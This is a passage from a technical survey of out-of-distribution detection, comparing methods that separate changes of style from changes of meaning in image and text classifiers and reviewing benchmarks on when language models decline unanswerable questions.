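A system needs a detector that separates changes of appearance from changes of meaning so that it can send each refused input to the right place. The training data alone don't determine which changes count as changes of meaning, so each method relies on something extra. This may be an assumption about images, unlabelled inputs from the place of use, the names of the classes, or labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. A method is useful only if the developer has that extra information in time.

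### Subtracting style from the score

Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum detection, proposed measuring how unusual an image is overall and then subtracting how unusual its style is. Suppose the features $x$ of an image contain information about meaning, $x_s$, and about style, $x_n$. If the two are independent, then

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$$

Dividing by $p(x_n)$ and taking logarithms gives the SEM score, which is higher for more familiar images:

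$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Yang and colleagues estimate $p(x)$ from the network's final features, using a mixture of normal distributions with one component per class. They estimate $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel, using a mixture of three normal distributions. They also fine-tune the network on training pictures and blends of two pictures, so that the style model gives ordinary pictures a higher probability and blends a lower one. These steps require only the training set.

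These are average AUROCs (in per cent) on the three full-spectrum benchmarks:

| Benchmark and new classes | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near-OOD | 31.6 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
| DIGITS, far-OOD | 54.2 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| OBJECTS, near-OOD | 65.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| OBJECTS, far-OOD | 67.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| COVID, near-OOD | 45.5 | 80.0 | 97.2 |
| COVID, far-OOD | 53.2 | 82.4 | 81.7 |

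SEM improves most on near-OOD images, including notMNIST letters, where it reaches 96.74%. Its 69.7% on far-OOD digits is poor, although the older scores did worse.

Subtracting the style term accounts for less of the improvement than the design suggests. On DIGITS, $\log p(x)$ alone had a near-OOD AUROC of 87.28%, and the subtraction raised it by only 1.2 points. Most of the near-OOD gain therefore came from the model of the final features. The subtraction helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%, but the style statistics alone reached 72.58%.

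SEM performs worse than the older energy score when no restyled images are present, so a user whose camera never changes would be better off with the energy score. With MNIST digits as the only familiar data, SEM's AUROC was 95.02% on clothing and 77.26% on textures, while the energy score's exceeded 99.8% on both.

### Where the independence assumption fails

In many collections of images, style and meaning go together. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs and half show cars, but 98% of the dogs are on green grass and 98% of the cars are on grey roads. Dogs on grey roads then make up 1% of the photographs, and grey backgrounds make up 50%. If SEM used these proportions, it would give a dog on a road 0.01/0.50, or 2%, although dogs make up half the training set. A dog on grass would get 98%. Without independence, the formula gives

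$$\log p(x) - \log p(x_n) = \log p(x_s \mid x_n)$$

which measures how common the content is *for that style*. SEM can therefore raise a false alarm when a familiar object appears in a setting that is familiar only from other objects.

The opposite error is possible when the style is very rare. Suppose a digit has $\log p(x) = -40$ and $\log p(x_n) = -5$, so its SEM score is −35. A texture with $\log p(x) = -100$ and $\log p(x_n) = -70$ would score −30. The texture then counts as more familiar than the digit, because subtracting $\log p(x_n)$ raises its score by 70 and the digit's by only 5. This adjustment is too large if the final features have lost some of the style information in the first layer, since SEM then subtracts strangeness that $\log p(x)$ never included.

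Over-correction of this kind may explain SEM's worst result. In the COVID benchmark, its AUROC for distinguishing chest X-rays from CIFAR-10's small colour photographs of animals and vehicles was 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis score. These photographs differ from X-rays in both style and meaning, so they should be among the easiest images to refuse.

### Training the classifier to ignore style

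Data augmentation addresses the problem earlier, by making the network's features less sensitive to style. In their OpenOOD experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined AugMix with a score called SHE. AugMix, which TrustLoRA also uses, trains the network on distorted copies of images. SHE compares an image's features with the typical features of its predicted class. In the full-spectrum ImageNet test, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, compared with 66.2% for MOS, the best detector in the earlier comparison.

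The extra information here is the developer's list of changes that never alter a label. A developer can usually write this list before deployment, but its contents depend on the task. A network that sorts cats from dogs can sensibly be trained to ignore colour, but the same training would harm one that sorts ripe fruit from unripe. The list may also omit changes that occur in practice. Baek and colleagues, for example, found that training on digital distortions didn't help with changed camera settings.

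### Learning from unlabelled inputs in use

Instead of guessing which changes will occur, a developer can collect inputs after deployment. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe such inputs as an unlabelled mixture of three sources:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of restyled familiar inputs and $\pi_s$ is the share from new classes. The developer also has the original labelled training set, but doesn't know which source each new input came from.

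An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to give a positive energy to as much of the mixture as possible, while keeping the energy of nearly all the labelled examples negative. This works if everything unusual in the mixture belongs to a new class. If the mixture also includes restyled pictures of familiar classes, WOODS trains the network to give those a positive energy too. In one test, half the mixture was CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise and a tenth was house numbers. After WOODS training, the network classified 52.8% of noisy pictures correctly, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary network.

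Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, adds a safety margin $\eta$, which is a negative number. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the $m$ unlabelled inputs and $x_j$ for the $n$ labelled ones, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0\}$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(x_j) \ge \eta\} \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}(x_j) \ne y_j\} \le \tau$$

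The first line counts the unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts. The constraints limit the share of labelled examples whose energy is above the margin and the share that the network misclassifies. In practice, smooth functions replace these counts. The network has to raise the logits of the labelled examples to push their energy well below zero, and this tends to raise the logits of similar restyled pictures too. WOODS is the special case $\eta = 0$.

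The results for noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers depended strongly on the margin:

| Margin $\eta$ | Accuracy on noisy pictures (%) | House numbers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary pictures (%) | Share of the mixture flagged at zero energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8 | 2.1 | 58.5 |
| −2 | 58.5 | 3.2 | 55.5 |
| −10 | 84.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| −20 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 16.2 |

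A larger margin improved classification but caused more house numbers to be accepted. Bai and colleagues chose −10 because the share of flagged inputs drops sharply there, a drop that a developer can observe without labels.

The last column also shows that more than 40% of the pictures flagged at the chosen margin are false alarms. House numbers make up only 10% of the mixture, but the detector flags 17.3% of it, so at least 7.3 percentage points must be familiar pictures. The paper's main comparisons don't include this error, because they measure accuracy on noisy pictures whether or not the detector would have accepted them.

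SCONE detected some unfamiliar pictures better than ordinary detectors that never saw the mixture, and others worse. It accepted 10.9% of house numbers, slightly fewer than the Mahalanobis score (12.9%) and far fewer than the energy score (35.6%). On cropped pictures of scenes, it accepted 10.2%, while the energy score accepted 8.3% and ViM 5.9%. SCONE had the advantage of training on unlabelled pictures from the same collections as the test pictures. Its benefit was clearer in classification, where its accuracy on noisy pictures was about ten points higher than the ordinary network's.

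### What SCONE assumes about the mixture

Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proof for two classes. They assume that every restyled input lies within a distance $\delta$ of a training example with the same label in feature space. They also assume that the difference between the two logits changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every training example is correctly classified with energy below $\eta$, its logit difference is greater than $-2\eta - 2\log 2$. Moving to the restyled input can reduce the difference by at most $L\delta$, so the classifier still gives the right answer if

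$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, a margin below about −1.69 is enough.

The proposition also states that the detector will accept the restyled input, but this is trivially true in the simplified set-up. The two logits are fixed at $u$ and $-u$, and $e^u + e^{-u}$ is never less than 2, so the energy can never exceed $-\log 2$. A detector that flags positive energy therefore accepts every input, including cars and textures. The proof explains why a margin can improve classification, but not how SCONE would recognise a new class.

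A developer could collect the unlabelled mixture by running the system for a while, but the method would not protect the first users. The mixture has to contain the new classes that the detector should later refuse. If a kennel collects its sample before the first fox arrives, the sample will contain no foxes for SCONE to learn from.

### Following a stream as its appearance changes

Some changes affect every input at once, as when fog settles over a road. Familiar and unfamiliar objects then both look foggy, and comparing them with clear training photographs may be less useful than comparing them with each other. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, present a method called DART that does this without labels or training data at the place of use. It keeps two reference points in feature space, one for familiar inputs and one for new classes, and updates them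 as batches arrive:

1. For the first batch, DART sorts the inputs by softmax confidence and divides them into two groups. It picks the cut that leaves the least variation within the groups, then averages the features of each group to get the two reference points.
2. For each later batch, it scores every input by its relative distance to these points.
3. It divides the batch again, this time by the new scores, and ignores inputs that lie unusually far from their group's reference point.
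4. It moves each reference point part of the way towards the new group average.
5. Every tenth batch, it compares the points with a group of high-confidence inputs and swaps them if they seem to be the wrong way round.

If $d_I$ is the distance to the familiar point and $d_O$ the distance to the new-class point, the score is

$$R(x) = 1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

An input at distances 2 and 6 gets a score of 0.75, so it counts as fairly familiar. DART calculates scores at several layers of the network and averages them, because noise and blur disturb different layers.

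Lee and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet pictures and five sets of new classes, and applied the same severe corruption to both. Across 15 corruptions, its average AUROC was 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for ODIN, the next best method. Some detectors that relied on stored training data did worse than guessing, including the single-layer Mahalanobis score (26.3%), ViM (30.3%) and nearest neighbour (37.8%). DART's advantage nearly disappeared on ImageNet-O, where it scored 66.6% and the next best method scored 65.8%. ImageNet-O contains new objects, but its pictures are about as complex as ImageNet's.

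The CIFAR-100 results also show a limit of augmentation. Lee and colleagues used a network already trained with AugMix, but the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 75.3% on ordinary pictures to 61.6% on corrupted ones. DART reached 77.7%, and OODD, a rival method that stores training features and a changing collection of unfamiliar ones, reached 83.6%.

### When the stream misleads DART

DART's update rule does not refer to meaning. The cut divides each batch in two even if every input is familiar. If a kennel had one clear camera and one dirty camera but no foxes, the cut might separate the images by camera.

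In an experiment where familiar pictures had the most severe corruption and new-class pictures had a milder one, DART's AUROC fell below 0.4%, which means that it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the badly damaged familiar pictures got lower softmax confidence than the new ones, so the check in step 5 did not correct the mistake. They consider such unequal corruption unlikely when all the inputs come from the same environment. That is reasonable for fog, but not for a hospital that receives scans from several machines.

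The proportion of new classes matters too. Half the inputs in the main tests came from new classes, which is far more than most systems would receive. With a different network and wildlife photographs as the new classes, the results were as follows:

| Share of familiar inputs | Usual start, AUROC (%) | Balanced start and slower updates, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5 | not tested |
| 80% | 93.9 | not tested |
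| 90% | 70.3 | 96.2 |
| 95% | not tested | 95.3 |
| 99% | not tested | 89.2 |

The balanced start solves much of the problem in the experiment, but it would be hard to arrange in practice. It consists of five batches of 200 inputs, half of them from new classes, so it requires 500 new-class inputs. If only 1% of inputs came from new classes, the system would have to receive about 50,000 inputs to collect that many, and somebody would have to pick them out, which is the task the detector is meant to perform.

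Even with the balanced start, the method would raise many false alarms when new classes are rare. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it also accepts about 30% of new-class inputs. If 9,900 of 10,000 inputs were familiar, it would correctly flag about 70 of the 100 new-class inputs and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones.

DART also works best when the new inputs resemble each other. Its AUROC stayed above 91% when the new inputs came from two collections of new classes, but fell to 68.1% when Lee and colleagues mixed all five collections, because a single average then represents very different pictures. The method would suit a roadside camera that records a few recurring kinds of unfamiliar object better than a public service that accepts any upload.

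### Comparing the parts of an object

A drawing of a basket has different colours and textures from a photograph of one, but usually still has a handle above a body. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses this kind of regularity. Its method, CoOD, works with CLIP, which can compare pictures with written descriptions, and needs no further training. It has five steps:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each taught class.
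2. CLIP's responses show roughly where the object and its parts are, and CoOD enlarges the object and blurs whatever lies outside the part it is examining.
3. CoOD compares each part with its description.
4. It matches small patches of the object with patches in a sample of training pictures and checks whether their positions agree after shifting, rotating or stretching.
5. It adds the scores for parts and arrangement, with a weight on the second.

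For a class $y$ with parts $\mathcal{P}_y$, the score for parts is

$$\text{CSS}_y(x) = P(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp})$$

where $x_{yp}$ is the picture with everything except part $p$ blurred. Suppose CLIP gives a bucket an 80% probability of being a basket. If the match is 70% for the handle but only 30% for the body, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A real basket with matches of 70% and 90% would get 0.64. The arrangement score is for objects whose parts look right separately but are in the wrong places, such as a cup with its handle on the inside.

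In the test with restyled pictures, the familiar data were sketches, artistic renditions, difficult photographs and newly collected photographs of 314 ImageNet classes. The new data were ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. FPR95 here is the share of new-class pictures that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones:

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 61.3 | 87.1 |
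| Energy | 59.4 | 87.8 |
| ViM | 64.7 | 80.1 |
| Logit gap | 67.6 | 78.9 |
| GL-MCM | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| CoOD, fast version | 68.3 | 80.2 |
| CoOD | 79.6 | 58.1 |

The logit-gap score comes from *Revisiting Logit Distributions*, and GL-MCM adds local image patches to CLIP's usual confidence score. CoOD beats the best of these methods by over 10 points of AUROC and over 20 points of FPR95, but it still accepts more than half of the pictures from new classes.

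This test is demanding because nearly all the images in unusual styles belong to familiar classes. For the same reason, a detector could raise its score by treating an unusual style as a sign of familiarity. The test has no drawings of new classes, so it can't show whether CoOD would refuse them.

The results are less clear on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. With 104 familiar classes, CoOD had a lower AUROC than ODIN (93.6% against 95.1%), but it accepted slightly fewer new-class pictures at the 95% threshold (23.9% against 26.1%). The maximum logit did better when the familiar pictures came from ObjectNet (92.8%) than when they were ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes (81.3%), so this change of appearance doesn't make detection harder for every score.

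CoOD outperforms its rivals on the restyled ImageNet pictures only in its full version, which processes 1.5 pictures a second on the paper's hardware. The fast version, which compares the same lists of parts with features of the whole picture, processes 85 a second but does no better than the rivals. The paper suggests that the arrangement score explains the full version's advantage. This is plausible because a drawing often preserves an object's layout, but the paper tests the method's components separately only on ordinary pictures.

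Most of the extra information would be available before deployment, namely the class names, a pretrained language model, CLIP and a small sample of training pictures. Class names give the system more information about what the developer means than numbers could. The approach suits birds and furniture better than tissue samples or satellite images, where a class may have no standard parts.

CoOD also needs a value for the weight on arrangement. The paper suggests choosing it with a validation set or with rotated and blurred pictures as artificial OOD examples. A blurred dog is still a dog, so choosing the weight with such pictures favors values that make the detector refuse some restyled familiar inputs. The effect is probably small, since results barely changed across the weights tested.

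### Naming the kind of shift

The methods so far still combine their evidence into one score. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a user can't tell from a single score which response is appropriate. Suppose a detector gives foxes and blurred dogs the same score. If 10% of one camera's pictures show blurred dogs, 10% of another's show foxes, and the rest are alike, the detector flags the same share from both cameras at every threshold.

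Jaziri and colleagues prove a general version of this. They divide inputs that share the same score into two groups and change the proportions of the groups, which produces different sources of data with identical distributions of scores. The proof shows that such sources exist, but not that blur and new classes will have the same scores in practice. A detector that computes a list of numbers instead of a single score has the same limitation wherever different pictures produce the same list. This should happen less often when the list is longer and more varied.

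Their method, DISC, builds such a list with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from familiar pictures. DISC adds a known amount of noise to an input, lets the network clean it and compares the noisy picture with the cleaned one. It repeats this at several noise levels $\sigma$ and with several measures of difference $d^{(m)}$:

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big)$$

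Here $x_\sigma$ is the noisy picture and $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ the cleaned one. The measures cover pixel values, local structure, texture, fine detail and the features of other networks. Ten noise levels and six measures, for example, would give 60 numbers per picture. Jaziri and colleagues include simple measures of texture because a trained network may have learned to ignore the property that has changed.

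They tested whether these numbers identify the source of an unfamiliar picture. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the five groups were butterflies, handwritten digits, flipped pictures, pictures with blacked-out pixels and pictures with small adversarial changes. With ImageNet, they used three ImageNet variants, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. One test grouped pictures automatically, and another trained a small classifier on labelled examples:

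| Information for each picture | CIFAR-10, automatic groups (%) | CIFAR-10, trained classifier (%) | ImageNet, automatic groups (%) | ImageNet, trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 35.5 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis score | 49.4 | 49.6 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Ten ordinary scores together | 49.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 | 33.7 |
| DISC | 51.2 | 71.3 | 47.8 | 62.0 |

The figures are the shares of pictures assigned to the right group. On CIFAR-10, the ten ordinary scores together did about as well as DISC with a trained classifier. Using several scores was clearly better than using one, but the scores didn't have to come from a diffusion model. DISC's advantage was much larger on ImageNet.

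A detector can separate these groups without separating covariate from semantic shift. For example, it can learn to recognise handwritten digits by their black backgrounds without learning that they belong to new classes. The ImageNet test also puts two kinds of covariate shift, corrupted photographs and difficult photographs of taught classes, in separate groups. Jaziri and colleagues intended this, because different changes of appearance may need different responses. But a user who wants to send every new class to a specialist can't assume that the detector will recognise a new class that wasn't among its examples.

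Instead of subtracting one of SEM's two numbers from the other, a developer could use them separately, checking the camera when the style probability is low and the content when the probability for the final features is low. The style model detects changes of source well, with near-perfect results on the older digit test. However, it can't detect whether an image in a new style also shows a new class. The final features also respond to style, so a drawing of a familiar object might trigger both warnings.

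DISC needs more information than SEM. To identify the kind of shift, it requires labelled examples of each kind, or at least the number of kinds and a collection of unfamiliar pictures to group. It also has to run the diffusion model at several noise levels for every input. Before deployment, a hospital could prepare examples of blur, faulty sensors and scans from a different machine, but not of a disease that nobody has yet described.

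## Evidence from text and language models

Text can also change in appearance or in meaning. The definitions used for images apply directly to a text classifier with a fixed list of labels. A general language model has no such list, because it can write anything in reply. The closest equivalents of taught and new classes are, respectively, questions the model can answer correctly and questions about something absent from its training data.

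| Question | Closest kind of shift | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| How many teeth does an adult dog have? | none | 42 |
| The same question in French, in dialect or with typing errors | covariate | 42 |
| Where did a certain dog breed originate? (The breed is invented.) | semantic | refuse |
| How much of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram should my dog get? | neither | ask for the dog's weight |

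The last row resembles an example in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models decline questions that have no definite answer. Every word and idea in the question is familiar, but the dose depends on a weight that the user left out, and training could not supply it. *AbstentionBench* lists six reasons to abstain: an unknown answer, a false premise, an answer that may be out of date, a matter of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Most of these have no counterpart in image classification.

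The translation is also inexact because the right response can depend on the model, as it can in failure detection. Rewording a question can also change more than its appearance. "Does this breed exist?" and "Where did this breed originate?" are about the same breed, but the second presupposes that it exists.

### Detectors for text classifiers

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tested detectors on each kind of shift separately. They divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which help to determine the label, and background features $\phi_b$, such as genre, which don't. A change in the second group is *background shift*, their name for what is here called covariate shift. Like the SEM score for images, their account assumes that the two groups are independent. By Bayes' rule, the background then cancels out of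 the label's probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)} = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)}$$

In theory, a classifier's confidence should therefore ignore background shift, while an estimate of $p(x)$ should respond to both kinds. For confidence, they used the maximum softmax probability of a classifier called RoBERTa. For $p(x)$, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on the familiar texts and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when the model finds the words harder to predict:

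$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. SNLI, RTE and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second.

| Familiar texts | Changed texts | Shift | Accuracy, familiar → changed (%) | AUROC, perplexity (%) | AUROC, confidence (%) |
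|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | background | 93.8 → 94.4 | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Business reviews | Short film reviews | background | 98.2 → 88.9 | 98.9 | 85.9 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 90.1 → 67.5 | 94.6 | 78.7 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 75.1 → 82.0 | 81.2 | 45.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 84.8 → 76.5 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | semantic | – | 60.2 | 78.9 |
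| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | semantic | – | 75.4 | 88.8 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 dataset pairs with background shift, and confidence did better on both pairs with new classes. But the test counts every changed text as out-of-distribution, so a high AUROC under background shift often means false alarms. The classifier trained on film reviews was slightly more accurate on business reviews, yet perplexity ranked the business review as stranger in almost 99% of comparisons between a business review and a film review. Confidence tended to respond more where accuracy fell, as a failure detector should. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be better than detecting the change when the shift is mainly in the background.

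Perplexity did not detect every change of appearance. For MNLI pairs with one misspelled word, the AUROC was 43.9% for perplexity and 57.7% for confidence. Both are close to chance (50%), so neither detector would have raised many extra false alarms over a single typing error. Repetition gave changed texts lower perplexity than ordinary ones, making them appear more familiar, because repeated words are easy to predict. When the phrase "and true is true" was added five times to the first sentence of each pair, the AUROC of perplexity was 19.6%.

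### Answering questions from an unfamiliar source

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) counted wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs. It used BERT, another early language model, trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase from its passage. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as questions about news articles or trivia, and all of them had answers.

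The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 49% in four of the other collections, and 18% in the fifth. Refusing every question from a new source would therefore have discarded many correct answers. But when the model's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time in the other half of the test, so a single confidence threshold let through too many errors from the new source.

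To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much simpler program, called a *calibrator*, to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its seven inputs were the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a new source other than the one used in the test.

| Method | Share of questions answered at 80% accuracy (%) |
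|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another source | 56.1 |
| Best possible with this model | 74.9 |

A system that perfectly detected unfamiliar sources would answer all the SQuAD questions and refuse the rest, so it would answer 50% of the questions with 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than using the model's own confidence but clearly worse than the calibrator, which could accept the easier questions from the new source.

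The calibrator used appearance. Without passage length as an input, it answered only 51.7% of questions at the same accuracy. Passage length doesn't affect the right answer, but it differs between sources, and long passages contain more wrong phrases to choose from.

The same methods did badly on questions with no answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look like the ordinary ones but can't be answered from the passage. With the best thresholds, the calibrator handled 54.0% of this mixture correctly, and using the model's confidence gave 53.1%. Always giving the more common response would have scored 48.9%. The unanswerable questions are the text equivalent of new classes that look like old ones, and a model trained only on answerable questions gets all of them wrong.

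### Whether general models decline unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by taking problems from existing mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. This removed the facts needed for an answer but left the familiar style of the test almost unchanged. A separate language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

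AbstentionBench tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in a medical one. When the models abstained, they were usually right to, and their main error was answering questions they should have declined. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after writing that they were unsure.

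*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested newer models on a closer equivalent of a new class. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Two people rated a sample of the invented terms and found them about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, so style alone is unlikely to reveal which terms are invented.

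The table gives the percentage of responses that didn't abstain, for about a thousand of the terms. An ideal model would score 0% throughout.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
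| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely said that an invented term existed, but it explained the meaning of about two in five such terms. The models therefore often had enough information to treat a term as doubtful, but still answered when the question presupposed that it was real. The low figures for dates may understate how often the models accepted invented terms, because a reply that no date is recorded counts as abstention even if it treats the term as real.

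The two benchmarks gave partly conflicting results on reasoning. *AbstentionBench* found that longer reasoning generally made models worse at abstaining, whereas in *PhantomBench* GPT-OSS made up fewer answers at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. The GPT-OSS figures exclude responses that exceeded the length limit before reaching an answer, which happened often at the medium setting and may have affected the comparison.

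Jung and Gonen also asked the models about real terms and names. The models that were best at declining questions about invented ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common real ones, so part of their success came from a general reluctance to answer. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Abstention seems to depend more on how often a concept appeared in a model's training data than on whether the concept exists. Declining questions about rare concepts is reasonable if the model is likely to get them wrong, but it is a false alarm whenever the model could have answered.

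Web search often helps, because a search for an invented term finds nothing. Jung and Gonen point out that a search for a rare real term may still return a few results that mislead a model, and that some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model search the web.

### Rewording and the decision to abstain

Translation changes a mathematics problem almost entirely in appearance, since a problem without a solution has none in any language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) compares solvable and unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek. When a prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, models built for many languages flagged the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly flagged solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. Some of these mistaken refusals may still have prevented errors, if the models were worse at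 mathematics in Greek.

Models that developers had adapted to one language showed the opposite pattern. French-Alpaca-8B abstained most in French and Llama-Krikri-8B most in Greek, and each model's correct and wrong refusals both rose in that language. So a more familiar language does not always lead to fewer refusals, and how developers adapt a model can matter more.

The format of a question can also change whether a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstain more on logic problems when "Unknown" is among the answers. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had almost the same effect. When the extra option was "Triangular", models chose it for over 30% of problems in one dataset and 14% to 21% in another. The paper concludes that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But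 in one response it quotes, the model writes that it can't determine the answer and picks "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option may therefore also have given models a way to express doubt they already had.

Earlier statements in a conversation can have an even larger effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received neutral evidence and a claim about the answer. When the claim appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, a Gemma model's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on the claim, the abstention rate rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and replies that it couldn't do so were counted as abstentions. Because this changed the task as well as the wording, the experiment can't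 separate the two effects, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

Dialect, register and typing errors are different changes again, and these results may not carry over to them.

### Familiar names as a trigger

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside language models for the signal that leads them to answer or decline. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, to find features that were active mainly for one group. If $f$ is the share of entities in a group for which a feature is active, its score as a detector of unknown entities is

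$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. Ferrando and colleagues calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four types. The best features were in the middle layers of the network.

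In their examples, the unknown-entity feature is active for both "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", which are slight alterations of famous names. The first is a covariate shift, because a reader would take it for a typing error and still know who was meant. The second, if the user typed it on purpose, is a semantic shift, because it names a film that the model can't recall. These two examples don't show how often a misspelt name leads a model to refuse.

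To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's activations while it processed a question:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect on the refusal rate, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The changes were about twice as large as the activations, so the experiment shows that the features can cause refusals but not how much they contribute in ordinary use.

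The unknown-entity feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name. Those parts normally retrieve facts about the entity, so the feature seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that lead to a "can't answer" response is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress the default and the model answers. The model doesn't recognise the name "Michael Batkin", so it declines. When researchers activated the "known answer" features anyway, the model said that Batkin played chess.

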